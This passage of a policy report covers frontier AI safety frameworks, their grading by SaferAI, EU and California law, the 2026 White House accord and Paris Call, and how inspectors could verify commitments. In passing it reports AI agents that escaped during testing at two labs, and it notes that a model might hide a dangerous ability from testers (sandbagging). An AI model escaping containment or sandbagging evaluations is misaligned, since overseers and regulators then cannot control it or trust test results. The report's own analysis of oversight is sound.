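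SaferAI, a French non-profit group that rates AI companies, graded the 12 frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent:

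| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Oversight within the company | 20% | 75% |

A company could score low without breaking its word, because SaferAI's own researchers had proposed the standard and the Seoul signatories never promised to manage risk as nuclear plants do. The study also graded documents, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. The last column is more persuasive than the overall scores because it shows that the companies could promise much more by copying one another. The gap is widest for oversight, which needs no scientific breakthrough.

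The thresholds are the weakest part of the frameworks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most used phrases such as "may consider", which left them free to choose, even about whether to pause development. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a promise.

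Some companies have since weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments looser or less specific without clear justification. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training when it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping alone. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since a pause sets back the company that keeps its promise far more than its competitors.

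Companies have also been slow to publish what they promised. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of violating the Seoul commitments, but Google denied the accusation. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. At that time only Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to pay outsiders to check.

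### From promises to law

The idea of a safety framework became law within 16 months of the Seoul summit, much faster than the ten years that defenders of voluntary texts might reasonably ask for. The European Union published a code of practice for the largest models in July 2025, and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, that September.

The EU had already decided to regulate. Its member states gave the AI Act final approval on the day the Seoul summit opened, and the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The code details how they can do this. Companies may refuse to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the Act.

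California's law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, which Stelling and colleagues note must also cover models a company uses only internally. Each company, rather than officials, decides what to commit to in its framework, and officials can seek a fine if the company breaks those commitments.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Send to the EU's AI Office | Publish |
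| Who sets the risk thresholds | Each company | Each company, under the AI Office's supervision | Each company |
| Changes to the framework | No set procedure | Explain to the AI Office | Publish with reasons within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or one day if lives are at risk |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

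Both laws took the written framework and self-chosen threshold from the voluntary texts and added deadlines, recipients and penalties. A company with $40 billion in yearly sales could face a European fine of up to $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum fine.

However, a law that punishes broken promises can encourage vague ones. One company might promise to stop training if its model solves half the problems in a test of weapons knowledge, while another promises to "consider appropriate steps" if the risk becomes severe. If both models solve 60 per cent of the problems and both companies continue training, California could probably fine the first company but would have trouble fining the second. The first company's lawyers would advise it to copy the second company's wording. The duty to explain changes in public is a partial remedy, since critics could at least see that the company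 had removed its promise.

National rules therefore largely support the defenders' theory, although the Seoul commitments were only partly responsible for them. Companies invented the frameworks, the summit spread them, and regulators borrowed from them, much as regulators had borrowed from the space agencies' work on debris. The General Assembly's 2024 resolutions contributed nothing as specific.

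### The planned European investigations

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, restrict its sale in the EU and impose fines. Its first targets may be OpenAI and Anthropic. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies over the escaped agents, possibly that month, though Stanciuc adds that the decision might not come until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

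The Commission wants to know whether the agents hit organisations based in the EU. It may also have to establish that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach in October. If they are right, Europe's rules don't apply until after the stage at which these agents escaped.

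Punishing companies for incidents they have admitted can also discourage reporting, since a company that hides a breach may escape punishment while one that reports it is investigated. To counter this, fines for concealment would have to be larger or more certain than fines for the breach itself.

### The promises of autumn 2026

The breaches also led to new voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

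- controls on what models can do and which systems they can enter
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The companies largely wrote their own obligations. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord after a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the signing lunch, but neither company signed. The accord had no penalties and, at first, no dates.

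The accord's supporters disagree about how much more is needed. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

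The deadlines were set on 3 December. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that it would have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a softer promise about the boards, whose committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

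This is still a real change for some of the companies. SaferAI gave seven of the 12 companies it studied a score of zero on internal audit. Those 12 included all six companies behind the accord, so at least one of the six must have had no documented internal audit of its safety work. The quality of the new checks will depend on who does them. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, whose own company sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors.

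President Macron of France gathered a different group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, which signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the text weak. The Call's opening paragraphs, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), give as much space to the spread of AI as to its dangers. Macron went further in his own summary, saying that participants in the talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

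The United States and China have put the least in writing. After Xi's visit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026). In Shenzhen in November he said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

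| | White House accord | Paris Call | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Shutdown mechanisms and outside testing "where appropriate" | "Joint guardrails", with no published details |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Reporting | To each company's board, plus a public timetable for controls | Shared alerts about serious incidents | A channel for incidents |
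| Consequence of a breach | No penalty | No penalty reported | None announced |

The accord is the easiest of the three to check, because in January 2027 journalists can ask each company for its auditor's name. The name will not show whether the auditor saw the company's strongest models or only the ones on sale. The administration has also hinted at consequences outside the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

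### The UN route

Guterres and many developing countries want a broad UN agreement first. They argue that AI's risks cross borders, while most governments have no influence over the companies that create those risks. An agreement among all states would give those governments a voice, and nobody could dismiss it as rules written by a few rich countries.

The best precedent for AI safety commitments is the 1963 space declaration, which became a treaty within four years. But the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the main points before the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration, and each controlled its own rockets. There is no such agreement on AI, and the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. A consensus resolution could still be useful where no enforcement is needed, such as in setting a standard form for reporting AI incidents.

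### The route through the leading powers

Supporters of a smaller deal think limits are useful only if they bind the companies that can build frontier models. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of them, and other countries could join later. Middle powers hope to prepare for an agreement. In September 2026, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, though France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

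The 1963 understanding on orbital weapons and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also support this route. The US–China pledge on commercial hacking is a warning, because each side interpreted "national security" in its own way, and "human control" leaves similar room for interpretation. For example, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in two minutes takes part in the decision but has little control over it.

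It would be harder to repeat the landmine treaty's success with a frontier AI treaty that the leading powers did not join, because most signatories would have no frontier models to give up. The Paris Call partly avoids this problem by including companies. But companies can leave it more easily than countries can leave a treaty, and some of their competitors have not joined.

### The route through domestic law

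Supporters of starting with domestic law argue that it can bind companies now, without waiting for rival governments. Other countries can then copy the rules that work. A country with a large market can also apply its rules to foreign companies, as the United States did with its five-year rule for satellites.

Satellite licences are the closest precedent, and American driftnet law shows that one country can enforce an international commitment with penalties. But a satellite operator needs permission to launch and radio frequencies to make its satellite useful. An AI company can train a model and use it for its own research without selling it to anyone, which is why the European Act's research exemption matters.

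Domestic law also depends on politics at home. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. If the EU fines American companies, it may face American trade threats, whereas in the driftnet case such threats supported the rule.

### What inspectors could check

Verification is a problem for all three routes. An arms inspector can watch workers cut up a missile, and a patrol aircraft can photograph a driftnet, but a company that says it has deleted a dangerous model may still have a copy on a few storage drives. Biological weapons are a closer comparison because they present inspectors with much the same difficulty.

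Training a frontier AI model is easier to detect than work in a small biology laboratory because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Satellites can find large data centres, and governments can trace sales of the chips. This evidence shows that a company or country could train a powerful model, but not what it is training or which safeguards it uses.

Inspectors checking AI safety commitments would need access to the models, the test results and the staff. Tests may still mislead them, because an AI system might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean audit is also weak evidence if a careless company could easily have passed, as the Soviet Union's reports on its biological activities showed.

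Domestic regulators have the best chance of getting this access, because they can demand records and punish a refusal. No UN body can do that, and EU and California regulators can't do it to a Chinese company that does no business in their jurisdictions. Access across borders would require American and Chinese officials to let each other see some of their companies' work, which both governments regard as a national security matter.
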